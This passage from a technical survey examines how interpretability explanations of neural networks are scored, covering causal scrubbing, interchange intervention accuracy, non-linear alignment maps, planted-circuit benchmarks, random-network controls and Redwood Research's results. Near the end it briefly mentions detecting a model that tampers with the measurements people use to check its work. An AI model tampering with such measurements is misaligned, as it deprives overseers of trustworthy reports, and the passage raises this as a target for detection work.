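The counterpart of the identity interpretation in circuit analysis is the whole network proposed as the circuit. Its faithfulness is 1, and both kinds of completeness are perfect because nothing is missing. Only minimality, or a limit on the circuit's size, rules it out. Likewise, a high-level model that is an exact copy of the network has an IIA of 100%. None of the tests measures whether a person can learn anything from the explanation, so researchers have to require this separately, usually by preferring smaller explanations.

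A hypothesis can also pass without explaining the network if a researcher redraws the network's graph, which Redwood Research allows as long as the results on the dataset stay the same. The researcher could replace the network with a lookup table that lists the result for every input. If the network's loss is always zero, they could even replace the whole loss calculation with the constant 0. The hypothesis that no part of the input matters would then pass, because it is true of the new graph.

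Causal scrubbing can fail to distinguish two descriptions that always give the same answer. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tests the method on small graphs whose workings are known. One graph determines which of two positive numbers is larger by comparing their reciprocals, while the proposed explanation compares the numbers directly. The explanation has a scrubbed loss of 0, compared with 0.49 for random labels. Palumbo and colleagues show that IIA can't distinguish the two descriptions either. The node that stores $1/x_0$ has the same activation on any two inputs with the same $x_0$, so every swap works equally well under both descriptions.

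Allowing only linear translations between activations and symbols makes the two descriptions distinguishable, because no straight line passes through more than two points on the curve of $1/x$. With unrestricted translations, the descriptions are indistinguishable again, but the translation itself has to calculate the reciprocal. The next section discusses how unrestricted alignment maps can affect IIA.

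Causal scrubbing can still detect errors about internal structure. The same post also tested 24 explanations of a graph that adds four digits in a particular order. All 24 give the correct sum, but they differ in which partial sums they contain. Exchanging the first two digits correctly had no effect, because their sum stays the same. Other changes raised the scrubbed loss, which grew with the number of steps that the explanation got wrong. A commenter noted that causal scrubbing doesn't test how a network sorts if the explanation has a single node labelled "sort", but that an explanation can fail the test if it breaks sorting into the steps of an algorithm the network doesn't use.

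### Errors that cancel

The explanation in the reciprocal example at least predicts the right outputs. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* also describes explanations that predict the wrong outputs and still recover the full loss, because scrubbing lowers the loss on some inputs as much as it raises it on others.

In one example, the network should add up the numbers in a list. The last number is always −1 or 1, with equal probability. The network adds all the numbers correctly but then adds 2, so its absolute error is always 2. According to the explanation, the last number doesn't matter. Causal scrubbing therefore replaces it at random:

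- In half of the runs, the new number equals the old one and the error stays at 2.
- In a quarter, −1 replaces 1. The output falls by 2, which happens to correct the network's mistake, and the error is 0.
- In the last quarter, 1 replaces −1, and the error is 4.

The average error is still 2, and random labels give an error of 6, so the explanation recovers 100% of the loss. With squared error instead, the average would rise from 4 to 6, and the explanation would score below 100%. Comparing the loss input by input would also expose the problem, because the absolute error changes by 2 in half of the runs.

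The other example is a network that should output the XOR of two bits but always outputs the first bit. The false explanation is that it outputs the second bit. Both the intact and the scrubbed network have an average error of 0.5. The post counts this as 100% of the loss recovered, but shuffled labels also give an error of 0.5, so the usual formula would divide zero by zero. The addition example is better evidence because the network there does much better than chance.

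Cancellation is more likely when the network performs poorly, because a network that never makes a mistake can't do better on some inputs to make up for doing worse on others.

The main reason for comparing averages is that an explanation shouldn't have to account for noise. One commenter on the post objected that something harmless on one dataset can matter on the next. A leftover mechanism might only add noise during testing but ruin performance on new inputs, and an average loss would hide it. Both arguments appeal to how the network will generalise, but they differ over which ignored details are likely to matter later.

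An explanation can also raise the score by leaking the right answers into the scrubbed run. Suppose a network can either guess a bit or pass, and the bit depends on the input in a way the network can't compute. Passing always scores 0. In easy rounds, a right guess scores 2 and a wrong guess −1. In hard rounds, a right guess scores 10 and a wrong guess −20. The network guesses in easy rounds and passes in hard ones, so it averages 0.25 points per round if the two kinds are equally common.

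Suppose we test the false explanation that the network outputs its guess in easy rounds and the correct answer in hard rounds. For a hard round with the answer 1, causal scrubbing draws replacements from other inputs on which the explanation's output is 1. Half of these are easy rounds in which the network guessed 1. The scrubbed network therefore gives the right answer in half of the hard rounds and passes on the rest, for an average of 5 points, although the original network does not compute the answers to hard rounds. In easy rounds its average drops from 0.5 to 0.25, because half of the replacements are passes. Overall, it averages 2.625 points, more than ten times the original score.

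### The adversarial remedy

Buck Shlegeris suggested in the comments thinking of causal scrubbing as computing a prediction that follows from an explanation. If the explanation is correct, all the replacements together should leave the average result unchanged. Some false explanations pass because the predictions that follow from them are true.

He then asked why the test should use only the fullest set of replacements. If the explanation is correct, any smaller set should be harmless too, so an adversary could look for the set that makes the explanation look worst. As far as he could tell, this is equivalent to letting the adversary add a second hypothesis and then making only the replacements that both hypotheses allow.

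Another commenter pointed out that when the explanation treats several activations as interchangeable, the adversary could instead replace all of them with whichever one does the most damage. No added hypothesis can achieve this, because causal scrubbing draws at random from each interchangeable group.

We can try both attacks on the two examples of cancellation:

| Average absolute error | Network that adds 2 | Network that outputs the first bit |
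|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 2 | 0.5 |
| Ordinary causal scrubbing | 2 | 0.5 |
| Adversary adds a hypothesis | 2 | 0.75 |
| Adversary uses one activation for each group | 3 | 0.5 |

Adding a hypothesis can't expose the mistake in the addition example. No matter how the adversary groups the inputs, swaps from −1 to 1 and from 1 to −1 remain equally common, so their effects still cancel. Using 1 as the last number in every run exposes the mistake, because the error is then 4 when the true last number is −1 and 2 otherwise.

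The situation is reversed for the first-bit network. It is always right when the second bit is 0, so swaps among those inputs can only raise the error, and always wrong when the second bit is 1, so swaps among those can only lower it. An adversary can block the helpful swaps by adding the condition that the first bit matters whenever the second bit is 1, which raises the error to 0.75. Using one activation for each group fails here because any fixed output is right for one input in the group and wrong for the other.

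An adversary who could pick the worst replacement for each input separately would catch both errors. But the post predicts that any worst-case test would have other weaknesses, in particular that it would give less information about how wrong an explanation is. Adding hypotheses is also difficult because the adversary's hypothesis may use a different graph of the same network, and there may be no way to combine the two.

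## Tests on untrained networks and networks with a known mechanism

All three tests can accept a wrong explanation of a small network designed to fool them. Researchers can find out how easily this happens in practice by trying the tests on cases where they already know the answer.

Researchers can use an untrained network, whose parameters still have their random starting values, as a negative control. It can't do the task, so any explanation of how it does the task should fail the test. For a positive control, they can install a known mechanism in a network, so that the right explanation should pass and the others should fail. They can also use a network small enough for a computer to try every explanation of a certain kind, and count how many pass.

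### Every algorithm fits every network

DAS looks for the coordinates that store a high-level variable by training a rotation, which is a linear alignment map. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Denis Sutter and three colleagues ask what IIA still tells us if the map can be any invertible function. They prove that any algorithm for a task is then a perfect abstraction of any network that solves the task, provided that five assumptions hold:

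1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of text and of digital images.
2. Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some activation vector from which the rest of the network gives that answer, without a tie for first place.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in every layer.
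5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

Most of these assumptions are mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random parameters satisfies the second with probability 1, ignoring rounding error. An MLP can violate it, but no two inputs collided in the MLPs they tested. The third can fail in language models with very large vocabularies, where some tokens may never get the highest score, although earlier work found this to be rare.

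The proof builds the alignment map one layer at a time. We can illustrate it with the algorithm that the paper tests on IOI, which has one variable. This variable records whether the names come in the order ABAB ("Mary and John … Mary gave it to") or ABBA ("Mary and John … John gave it to"). The algorithm outputs the second name for ABAB and the first name for ABBA.

1. The map gives new coordinates to every activation vector that the network can reach, chosen so that each single coordinate identifies the whole vector. There are only countably many such vectors, so there are enough real numbers to do this. By the second assumption, each coordinate then also identifies the input.
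2. An interchange intervention takes one coordinate from the source and the others from the base. No input produces this combination, because its coordinates identify two different sentences. But it contains everything needed to run the algorithm. The swapped coordinate gives the source's word order, and the others give the base's names.
3. To continue the run, the inverse of the map has to turn the combination back into an activation vector. Since no input produces the combination, nothing restricts the choice. The map can therefore pick any unused vector from which the network gives the algorithm's answer. By the third assumption there is at least one such vector, and because the network is continuous, there is a whole region of them around it.

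If the base is "Mary and John … John gave it to" and the source has the order ABAB, the algorithm's answer after the swap is "John". The map looks up both sentences, computes "John", and selects a vector that makes the network output "John". The map has then computed the whole algorithm, and the network only had to represent different inputs differently and be able to produce each answer.

The fifth assumption is necessary because the definition of abstraction also covers ordinary runs, in which nothing is swapped. In these runs, applying an invertible map and then its inverse changes nothing, so the map can't correct a network's wrong answer. This limit doesn't apply when a swap combines two different inputs, so a network that can't do the task can still have a high IIA on such pairs.

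### Perfect scores on untrained networks

The theorem says that a suitable map exists, not that an optimiser can find it from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues tested this with three kinds of map. The identity map leaves the neurons as they are, and a greedy search assigns neurons to variables. The linear map is the orthogonal matrix of DAS. The non-linear map is a reversible neural network, which splits a vector into two halves, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and computes

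$$y_1 = x_1 + F(x_2), \qquad y_2 = x_2 + G(y_1)$$

in each of its layers. $F$ and $G$ can be complicated functions, but subtraction always undoes the two steps. Adding layers or making them wider gives a more powerful map.

The first task was hierarchical equality, which a three-layer MLP solved with over 99% accuracy. With the linear map, the results resembled those of the original DAS study. IIA for the high-level models that compute one or both equalities was much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones. With a ten-layer non-linear map, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. The linear result seems to locate the equalities in the early layers, but the non-linear result gives no such location.

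Sutter and colleagues then repeated the test on the first layer of an MLP with random parameters. The most powerful map reached an IIA of over 80% for the model with both equalities. Simpler maps did worse on the random network and improved gradually during training.

The high-level model that stores the identity of the first object failed with all three kinds of map, with IIA staying near 50%. Further experiments suggested that the network's activations do encode the first object but that the reversible network was too small to use this information, so the low IIA isn't evidence that the information is missing. Every algorithm would pass with an unlimited map, but some still fail with a map of practical size, and whether one fails depends on the size of the map as well as on the network.

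For IOI, Sutter and colleagues used Pythia, a family of language models in several sizes, with saved copies from many points in training. They intervened on the middle layer of models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learn the task, but with a non-linear map, the word-order algorithm had an IIA of 100% on untrained models of every size tested.

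The two smaller models never learn the task, but the algorithm could also be aligned with them, more accurately before training than after. The paper suggests that late in training, the activations of these models become concentrated in a few directions, which makes it harder for the map to distinguish inputs. If so, IIA was measuring how well the activations preserve the input, and an untrained network can preserve it better than a trained one.

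For the 410-million-parameter model, the paper reports the scores at different steps of training. The model starts to get the answers right around step 3,000. An eight-layer map has a nearly perfect IIA at every step, including step 0. A four-layer map does too, apart from a dip at step 1,000. Maps with one or two layers become perfect later in training. The linear map approaches a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and its IIA rises roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

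### Restricting the alignment map

One response to this last result is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues find this restriction intuitive but say they can't support it with an argument. A linear map is appropriate if the network stores its variables linearly, but that is one of the things researchers hoped to learn from the experiment. Even linear maps may contribute part of the solution. Their IIA was sometimes higher than the network's own accuracy, and earlier studies had sometimes found IIA above chance on random networks.

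*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats linearity as part of the wider question of which operations on a network can count as evidence that it implements an algorithm. It reports that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. The known examples come from smaller systems, such as recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols.

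Sutter and colleagues list evidence of non-linear encoding in language models, such as days of the week that lie on a circle. But this disagreement is partly about what "non-linear" means. A circle lies in a plane, and a rotation can isolate that plane if the researcher gives the variable two coordinates. A linear map can't, however, separate variables that the network has mixed non-linearly.

Another reply is that a genuine alignment should work on inputs it was not fitted to. The map in the proof overfits to an extreme degree, since it amounts to a lookup table for every combination of inputs. The trained maps overfit less, since they kept their high IIA on new test examples. But their IIA was low when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. The map had apparently learned how to handle particular names rather than where the network stores word order.

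The choice of test set therefore matters. DAS studies usually test on new pairs of inputs, but a map that has memorised the names in those pairs can pass that test. At least in this case, testing on new names detects the memorisation. The control is informative only if a correct alignment passes it, so a researcher also has to check that the trained network handles the new names.

Another option is to penalise the map for its complexity. Researchers who trained probes faced the same problem years earlier, because a powerful probe can memorise its labels. They tried comparing a probe's accuracy on the real labels with its accuracy on arbitrary ones, plotting accuracy against complexity, and measuring how many bits it takes to describe the probe together with its errors. Sutter and colleagues point out that the first method has already been used for causal abstraction, but that researchers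 never agreed on how much complexity to allow a probe.

More recent work allows some freedom in the map but tries to limit it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) accepts that many alignment maps can exist between the same network and high-level model. Its definition of a representation requires linear maps in both directions between activations and symbols, and neither map may lengthen any vector. This rules out maps that magnify tiny differences between activations into differences between symbols. *Parasite Features* (2026), on the other hand, argues that tying variables to single neurons may be too restrictive. A researcher cannot use either position to determine in advance which map is right for a new network.

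### A swap that works through an unused pathway

Even a linear map can find a direction that the network doesn't use. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023). According to Sutter and colleagues, a swap along the chosen direction changes the output by activating a parallel pathway, not by directly controlling the feature that the direction supposedly stores.

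A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a feature of the input is −1 or 1, equally often, and the network should output it. A layer contains two neurons, $u$ and $v$. Neuron $u$ stores the feature, but no later node uses it. Neuron $v$ is 0 on every input, but changing it would change the output. The feature reaches the output through a third neuron, $w$, outside this layer, and the output is $w + 2v$.

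Now take a base with the feature −1 and a source with the feature 1. We can swap $u$, swap $v$, or rotate the layer by 45 degrees and swap the coordinate that lies along the diagonal between them:

| | $u$ | $v$ | $w$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Source | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Base with $u$ swapped | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Base with $v$ swapped | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Base with the diagonal swapped | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

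Swapping either neuron alone has no effect, but swapping the diagonal gives the source's answer for every pair of inputs, so IIA is 100%. The diagonal combines the neuron that varies with the feature and the neuron that can influence the output. The swap pushes $v$ to 1, a value it never has on a real input, and this overrides $w$. DAS would be rewarded for finding this direction.

The other tests don't necessarily help. If we redraw the graph with the diagonal as a node and propose that node as the whole circuit, mean ablation of everything else, including $w$, leaves the output correct, so the faithfulness is 1. Mean ablation of only the diagonal brings the output to 0, so the normalised completeness is 0, the best possible score. Causal scrubbing with one random input for all the unimportant parts also leaves every output correct, because the run is the same as an interchange intervention.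 But with separate random inputs for $w$ and the other coordinate of the layer, a quarter of the outputs would have the wrong sign.

If we set both neurons in the layer to their average, which is 0, every output stays correct. So the layer can't be where the network normally gets its answer, whatever direction we find in it.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, including several of the developers of DAS, replied in 2024 that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the method. They also argued that whether these are illusions at all depends on the definition of causality. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu's group argued that an explanation found with DAS still lets researchers predict and manipulate the network.

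Both sides are partly right about the example. Someone who swaps the diagonal can set the output at will, and the explanation correctly predicts the result. But the network does not normally use the diagonal, and deleting the whole layer has no effect. Méloux and colleagues think the dispute goes away once researchers say what they want from an explanation. That seems right for the choice between controlling a network and describing it, but researchers who report only IIA have evidence that they can control the network, and often claim to have described it.

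### Counting every explanation of a small network

Each of these cases involves one explanation that passes when it shouldn't. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues investigated how many explanations of the same network pass at once. They trained MLPs on two-input logic gates such as XOR, keeping the networks small enough to search exhaustively.

They held the network, the behaviour and the criteria fixed so that all the explanations answered the same question. They counted two explanations as incompatible if the algorithms differed, or if the same algorithm was assigned to different parts of the network. They did not count an explanation as new if it only swapped the labels 0 and 1.

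Their first example is an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each, which computes XOR perfectly. They searched it in two ways:

- Starting from circuits, they tried every possible subset of nodes and edges, ran each as a network of its own, and kept those that still computed XOR perfectly. There were 85. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such that the gates agreed with the activations at every step. There were 535.8 such readings per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.
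- Starting from algorithms, they took two formulas for XOR and tried to match their intermediate gates with every possible group of neurons. They found 159 matches with an IIA of 100%, after removing redundant ones, and both formulas had some.

XOR can be written as several formulas with different intermediate gates, such as "$a$ or $b$, but not both" and "$a$ without $b$, or $b$ without $a$". Méloux and colleagues counted 56 formulas that a network of this kind could contain if each neuron copied a value or computed an AND or an OR, with negation allowed. The search that used two formulas therefore covered only a small fraction of them.

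They repeated the experiment with other gates and with hidden layers of two to five neurons:

| | Starting from circuits | Starting from algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of explanations, two neurons per layer | 38 | 8 |
| Median number of explanations, five neurons per layer | 910,000 | 3,700 |
| Networks with exactly one explanation | none | under 2% |

The medians exclude networks for which the search found nothing. The circuit counts are also lower bounds, because this experiment included only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network.

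Training one network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. This may be because a network trained on more gates has less spare capacity to support alternative explanations. Larger networks trained on a single task had more explanations. This is worrying because a researcher who studies one task in a large language model is usually looking at a tiny part of what the model does.

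Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger MLP to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't search all of it, so they searched its last few layers, which have three neurons each, and found 3,209 circuits that gave the right results. Each of these, combined with all the earlier layers, is a circuit for the whole task.

The count of 85 circuits overstates the problem, because adding a neuron that has no effect to a working circuit gives another working circuit. An unknown number of the 85 arise this way. The search tested only whether each circuit reproduces the behaviour, not whether it is complete or minimal. The paper defines IIA separately for each variable, so some of the 159 matches might fail if several variables were swapped together.

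However, Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the simplest or smallest explanation would still have left more than one. They also doubt that a single extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They suggest either no longer requiring a unique explanation and judging explanations by their usefulness, or adopting stricter criteria that account for the parts an explanation leaves out. They point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics make the same predictions from different starting points. The comparison works less well for neural networks, because we can look inside a network and check whether a particular neuron computes an AND.

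### Networks with a planted mechanism

When 85 circuits pass, nobody knows which one is right if the network was trained in the ordinary way. One solution is to choose the mechanism first and then train a network to have it.

Interchange intervention training, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a network to implement a given high-level model. It reverses the roles in DAS by keeping the alignment fixed and training the network. The procedure performs an interchange intervention with a random base and source, then adjusts the network's parameters to move its output towards the high-level model's answer. Ordinary training on the task continues at the same time.

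InterpBench, a benchmark that Rohan Gupta and colleagues published in 2024, uses a stricter version of this procedure to make transformers with known circuits. This version also trains the network so that parts outside the planted circuit don't affect the output. Without this extra training, the network could carry out the planted algorithm but also contain a second mechanism elsewhere, as the network with two parallel chains does.

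Researchers can then run a discovery method such as ACDC on these networks, compare its output with the planted circuit, and count the edges it missed and the ones it added by mistake. A faithfulness score provides a different kind of evidence, because any of the 85 circuits for XOR would score equally well.

But the answer key comes from interchange interventions, so it has their limitations. A part that passes every swap during training could still hold something more detailed than its variable, like the BERT block that contained two words and not just the relation between them. This matters little for a circuit benchmark, where the key only has to list the parts involved in the task, but it would matter more for testing explanations of what each part stores.

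These results may not fully carry over to ordinary models. The stricter training deliberately removes backup mechanisms, while GPT-2 small has several for IOI, so a method that finds a clean, planted circuit could still miss much of a redundant one. Failures are more informative than successes, because if a method can't find a circuit in a network where everything else is inactive, there is little reason to trust it on an ordinary model.

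### Random networks as a null hypothesis

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time tested thousands of regions of its brain, and by chance some appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability has the same problem and should adopt a standard control for it.

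Their own equivalent of the dead salmon is a version of BERT with random parameters. They ran 300 film reviews through it and found that several components of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive. A simple probe also predicted this better than chance. The network had learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the words in a review, which carry information about the reviewer's opinion.

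They propose comparing every finding with what the same method finds in random networks. Let $T_{\text{obs}}$ be the score of an explanation of the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy or a circuit's faithfulness. The researcher makes $B$ random networks with the same architecture, runs the whole search again on each, and records the scores $T_1, \dots, T_B$. The estimated p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

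where $\#$ counts the random networks that score at least as high as the trained one. A small value means that random networks rarely do so well.

Repeating the search is important because it gives the random networks the same benefit as the trained one. If we apply this test to the eight-layer map on IOI, the trained and random networks all score about 100%, so the p-value is close to 1 and the perfect IIA is no evidence for the explanation.

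Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues tried the test on probes. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted the sentiment of reviews much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from 20 random versions. For parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly from the random versions. In a Pythia model, probes for the location of places passed the test in the last layers, even though the random versions kept the trained model's word embeddings.

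With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a result can be significant at the usual 5% level only if the trained network beats all 20. A researcher who tests 12 layers and uses the simplest correction, dividing 5% by 12, needs at least 239 random networks. That many is practical for a probe but much less so for a circuit search on a large model.

The choice of random network also affects the result. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues mention random parameters, randomly rotated activations and shuffled labels as options. Rotating the activations would be useless as a control for a linear probe, because the probe can learn the rotated direction. Randomising all the parameters tests whether training made any difference, while randomising all but the trained embeddings tests whether training the later layers did.

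The authors call this a very low bar. In the adding network from the first section, the false rule would easily beat random networks on ordinary accuracy. Passing shows that the score depends in some way on the trained network, but it doesn't distinguish a right explanation from a wrong one that is nearly as good. The planted mechanisms are meant to do that.

### Controls for causal scrubbing and circuit scores

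None of these studies scrubs an untrained network, and the usual score, loss recovered, would not work if they did. An untrained network does about as badly with the real labels as with shuffled ones, so the score's denominator is close to zero. Normalised faithfulness has the same problem.

Researchers could avoid this by explaining the random network's outputs instead of how it solves the task. They could measure how close a scrubbed or ablated run comes to those outputs, as they already do when they score circuits by KL divergence. As a control, they would then look for the smallest circuit in a random network that still reproduces that network's outputs. If circuits as small as the trained network's are easy to find in random networks, the size of the trained network's circuit is not evidence of much.

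Causal scrubbing and circuit scores have one advantage over IIA with a powerful map, because neither involves a trained map that could perform the computation credited to the network. But causal scrubbing lets researchers rewrite the graph, including by inserting an invertible map and its inverse into a layer, since this changes no output. If they used the map from the theorem, the network would still give the right answers when scrubbed under a hypothesis about the new coordinates, for the same reason that the hypothesis has a perfect IIA. Causal scrubbing therefore keeps its advantage only if researchers avoid such rewrites, which the score does not penalise.

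*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tests causal scrubbing on small graphs with a known mechanism, and Jenner and colleagues give counterexamples. Most of these examples were chosen to make a point, so they show which errors causal scrubbing can miss but not how often it misses them. Circuit scores have been tested more extensively, with the exhaustive searches, the planted circuits of InterpBench, and comparisons with random circuits of the same size.

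To estimate how often causal scrubbing accepts incorrect explanations, researchers would have to write many explanations of networks with planted mechanisms, some correct and some incorrect, and test them all. Interchange training could produce the networks. The incorrect explanations are harder to produce because they should resemble the mistakes that researchers actually make.

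## Trained models scored by scrubbing and by ablation

Researchers have no known correct explanation to check against when they study a network trained in the ordinary way, but they can still take an explanation supported by one kind of evidence and test it more strictly. Redwood Research did this when it introduced causal scrubbing, testing its own explanation of a small network and a widely accepted account of how language models repeat earlier text.

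### A network that checks parentheses

The small network is a transformer with three layers and two attention heads per layer. It classifies sequences of up to 40 parentheses as balanced, such as (()()), or unbalanced, such as )(. On randomly generated sequences, its accuracy is 99.99% and its loss is 0.0003.

A sequence of parentheses is balanced if it passes two tests. The count test requires equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The horizon test requires that opening parentheses never outnumber closing ones at any point when reading from right to left. According to the explanation, a head in the first layer computes the proportion of opening parentheses between each position and the end of the sequence, and MLPs turn these proportions into yes-or-no answers. Two later heads pass on the result of the count test, and a third passes on that of the horizon test.

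The researchers scrubbed a basic claim about these three later heads, then added more detail about where the heads get their information:

| Claims | Scrubbed loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads pass on the two results | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| The same, plus how two heads get the count result | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| The same, plus how the third gets the horizon result | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
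| All of these claims | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

The errors in the two added claims accumulate almost by simple addition, since 0.53 + 0.68 = 1.21.

A score of 72% is weaker than it sounds because the baseline is very poor. The network is so confident that shuffling the labels gives a loss of 4.30. Only 26% of the sequences are balanced, so a program that ignores its input and always assigns a 26% probability to "balanced" has a loss of 0.57. On the same scale, this program recovers 87% of the loss, more than the full explanation.

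The researchers acknowledged the comparison but still considered the result meaningful. The scrubbed network is overconfident, and they expected that rescaling its output would make it much better than a constant guess. The accuracies are consistent with this, at 82% for the network scrubbed under all the claims and 74% for always answering "unbalanced".

Mistakes in a claim were also hard to detect from its score. An early version of the basic claim, in which the first two heads checked only whether the counts were equal, recovered 88%. The heads also check that the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis, and adding this raised the score to 93%. Similarly, the claim that the two heads use the first-layer head's output recovered 88%, but replacing that output with one from a random input still recovered 84%.

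The test was much harsher on the horizon claim, because the third head looks for a failure at any position and the algorithm draws a separate random input for each position. If each of 40 draws had a 1% chance of producing a false alarm, a third of the balanced sequences would fail. The first version of the claim recovered 77%, with an average loss of 3.61 on balanced sequences. The test had found a real inaccuracy, since this version ignored the fact that the first-layer head also gives some attention to earlier positions. When the researchers accounted for this, the score rose to 84%.

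But the score also rose, from 77% to as much as 84%, when the researchers added detail to the original horizon claim about how the network computes each position's answer. More detail normally lowers the score. The new claim made the algorithm draw more inputs separately, which broke up correlations that had been hurting the scrubbed network. The researchers concluded that the improvement was unjustified and that scrubbing needs an adversarial check.

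### The textbook account of induction heads

An induction head continues a sequence that has occurred before. Suppose a text contains the name "Dursley", which the tokenizer splits into "D", "urs" and "ley". When "D" and "urs" appear again, the head finds the token that followed "urs" the first time and predicts "ley".

An attention head compares a query, computed at the current position, with a key at each available position, and copies a value from the positions where the two match. In the textbook account, the query comes directly from the current token, "urs", and the value comes directly from the token "ley". The key at "ley" comes from a head in the previous layer that records which token came before "ley".

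The post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests this account on a language model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. The model has two induction heads. Replacing their outputs with those from other texts raises the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and the score is the share of this increase that an explanation avoids:

| Explanation | Query | Key | Value | All three together |
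|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Revision 1 | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Revision 2 | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Revision 3 | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Revision 4 | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The revisions changed which information from the first layer could reach the induction heads:

1. Revision 1 let every first-layer head contribute, but only through its average attention to the current and previous tokens. Many heads attend partly to the current token and so change its representation in a predictable way.
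2. Revision 2 let the queries and keys use the last three tokens. This covers the possibility that the heads respond more strongly when two tokens in a row match, like "D" and "urs".
3. Revision 3 left four first-layer heads intact when computing queries and keys. One is the previous-token head. The others often attend to earlier copies of the current token, so their attention in a particular text differs greatly from their average.
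4. Revision 4 replaced part of this with a more specific claim. A first-layer head gets the same information from an earlier copy of a token as from the token itself, so the three copy-attending heads should behave as if they always attended to the current token. The new claim applied to the queries, while the keys and values stayed as in revision 2.

The researchers preferred revision 4 to revision 3, even though it scores five points lower, because it is more specific about what the heads do.

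The table also shows why it matters to test all the claims at once. The textbook account looks mostly right when only its claims about keys and values are tested, but it recovers only 35% as a whole. The researchers weren't surprised by this, and some of the people who wrote the original paper on induction heads had roughly guessed the result when the experiment was described to them. The textbook account seems to describe a real mechanism that these heads combine with several others.

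The 35% here and the 72% for parentheses use different baselines, so they can't be compared directly. Scrubbing under the textbook account raises the model's loss from 0.160 to about 0.194. With a baseline of shuffled labels and a loss of, say, 2, the same explanation would score 98%. The 35% is measured against the induction heads' own contribution, which makes it much more sensitive to errors in explaining those heads.

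The induction experiments are also closer to circuit tests than the parenthesis experiments. The interpretations in the induction experiments only remove connections, and all replacements for a given text come from one other text, so the 86% is a faithfulness score under resampling. It supports claims about which connections and positions matter, but it does not test whether the induction heads match tokens as the textbook describes.

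### IOI under scrubbing, and the developers' doubts

Redwood Research also scrubbed an explanation of IOI. In a later review of the project, Buck Shlegeris called the results "mediocre" but gave no figure. In Wang and colleagues' earlier test, the 26-head circuit kept 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference.

These two findings are compatible, because the 87% comes from mean ablation and doesn't depend on how the heads are labeled, whereas an inaccurate label can lower a scrubbing score. Without a figure and the exact hypothesis, we can't tell how much of the shortfall comes from the labels and how much from the change in ablation method.

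When Shlegeris first wrote that he didn't know what the percentages meant, he cited scores "like 20% and 50%" for the induction and parenthesis explanations, lower than those in the published posts. He wrote that he would have been inclined to call the explanations basically correct if the scores had been around 95%. With scores this low, he did not know how useful a partly correct explanation was. He thought such explanations could plausibly be good enough for making AI systems safe, or so incomplete as to be useless.

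In his later review, he still considered the score the most reasonable measure of how much of a behaviour someone has explained. He also thought the recursive algorithm was necessary, because he saw no simpler way to get one number for a whole explanation. But he doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a network that wasn't a toy, and expected that nobody would. The negative results contributed to Redwood Research's decision to stop working on interpretability a few months later.

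If faithful explanations are out of reach, measuring faithfulness precisely has little value. Shlegeris had earlier wanted to keep the score to guide the search for explanations. He now recommended replacing faithfulness scores with practical tasks, such as detecting when a model has tampered with the measurements people use to check its work.

One commenter asked whether this pessimism extended to circuits without labels, such as those ACDC finds, if they helped with a practical task. Another commenter answered that Shlegeris meant explanations a person can fully understand, and had no strong opinion on unlabelled circuits. This gap in the argument is important because a list of components could be accurate enough to help with editing a model even if nobody can say what each component does.

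Another commenter, who was enthusiastic about the method overall, worried that its standard for a legitimate circuit is too strict. The horizon claim partly supports this, because small errors at 40 positions combined into a large one. The objection is weaker for induction heads, where the low score led the researchers to several sources of information that the textbook account leaves out, and a reasonably specific revision reached 86%. The parenthesis results suggest that the standard may instead be too lenient, since an explanation with a wrong detail recovered 88%. No single percentage can serve as a pass mark, because the strictness of the test depends on the baseline and on how many separate inputs the hypothesis calls for.

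### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

One way to get better explanations is to train networks that are easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the parameters to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one parameter in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections.

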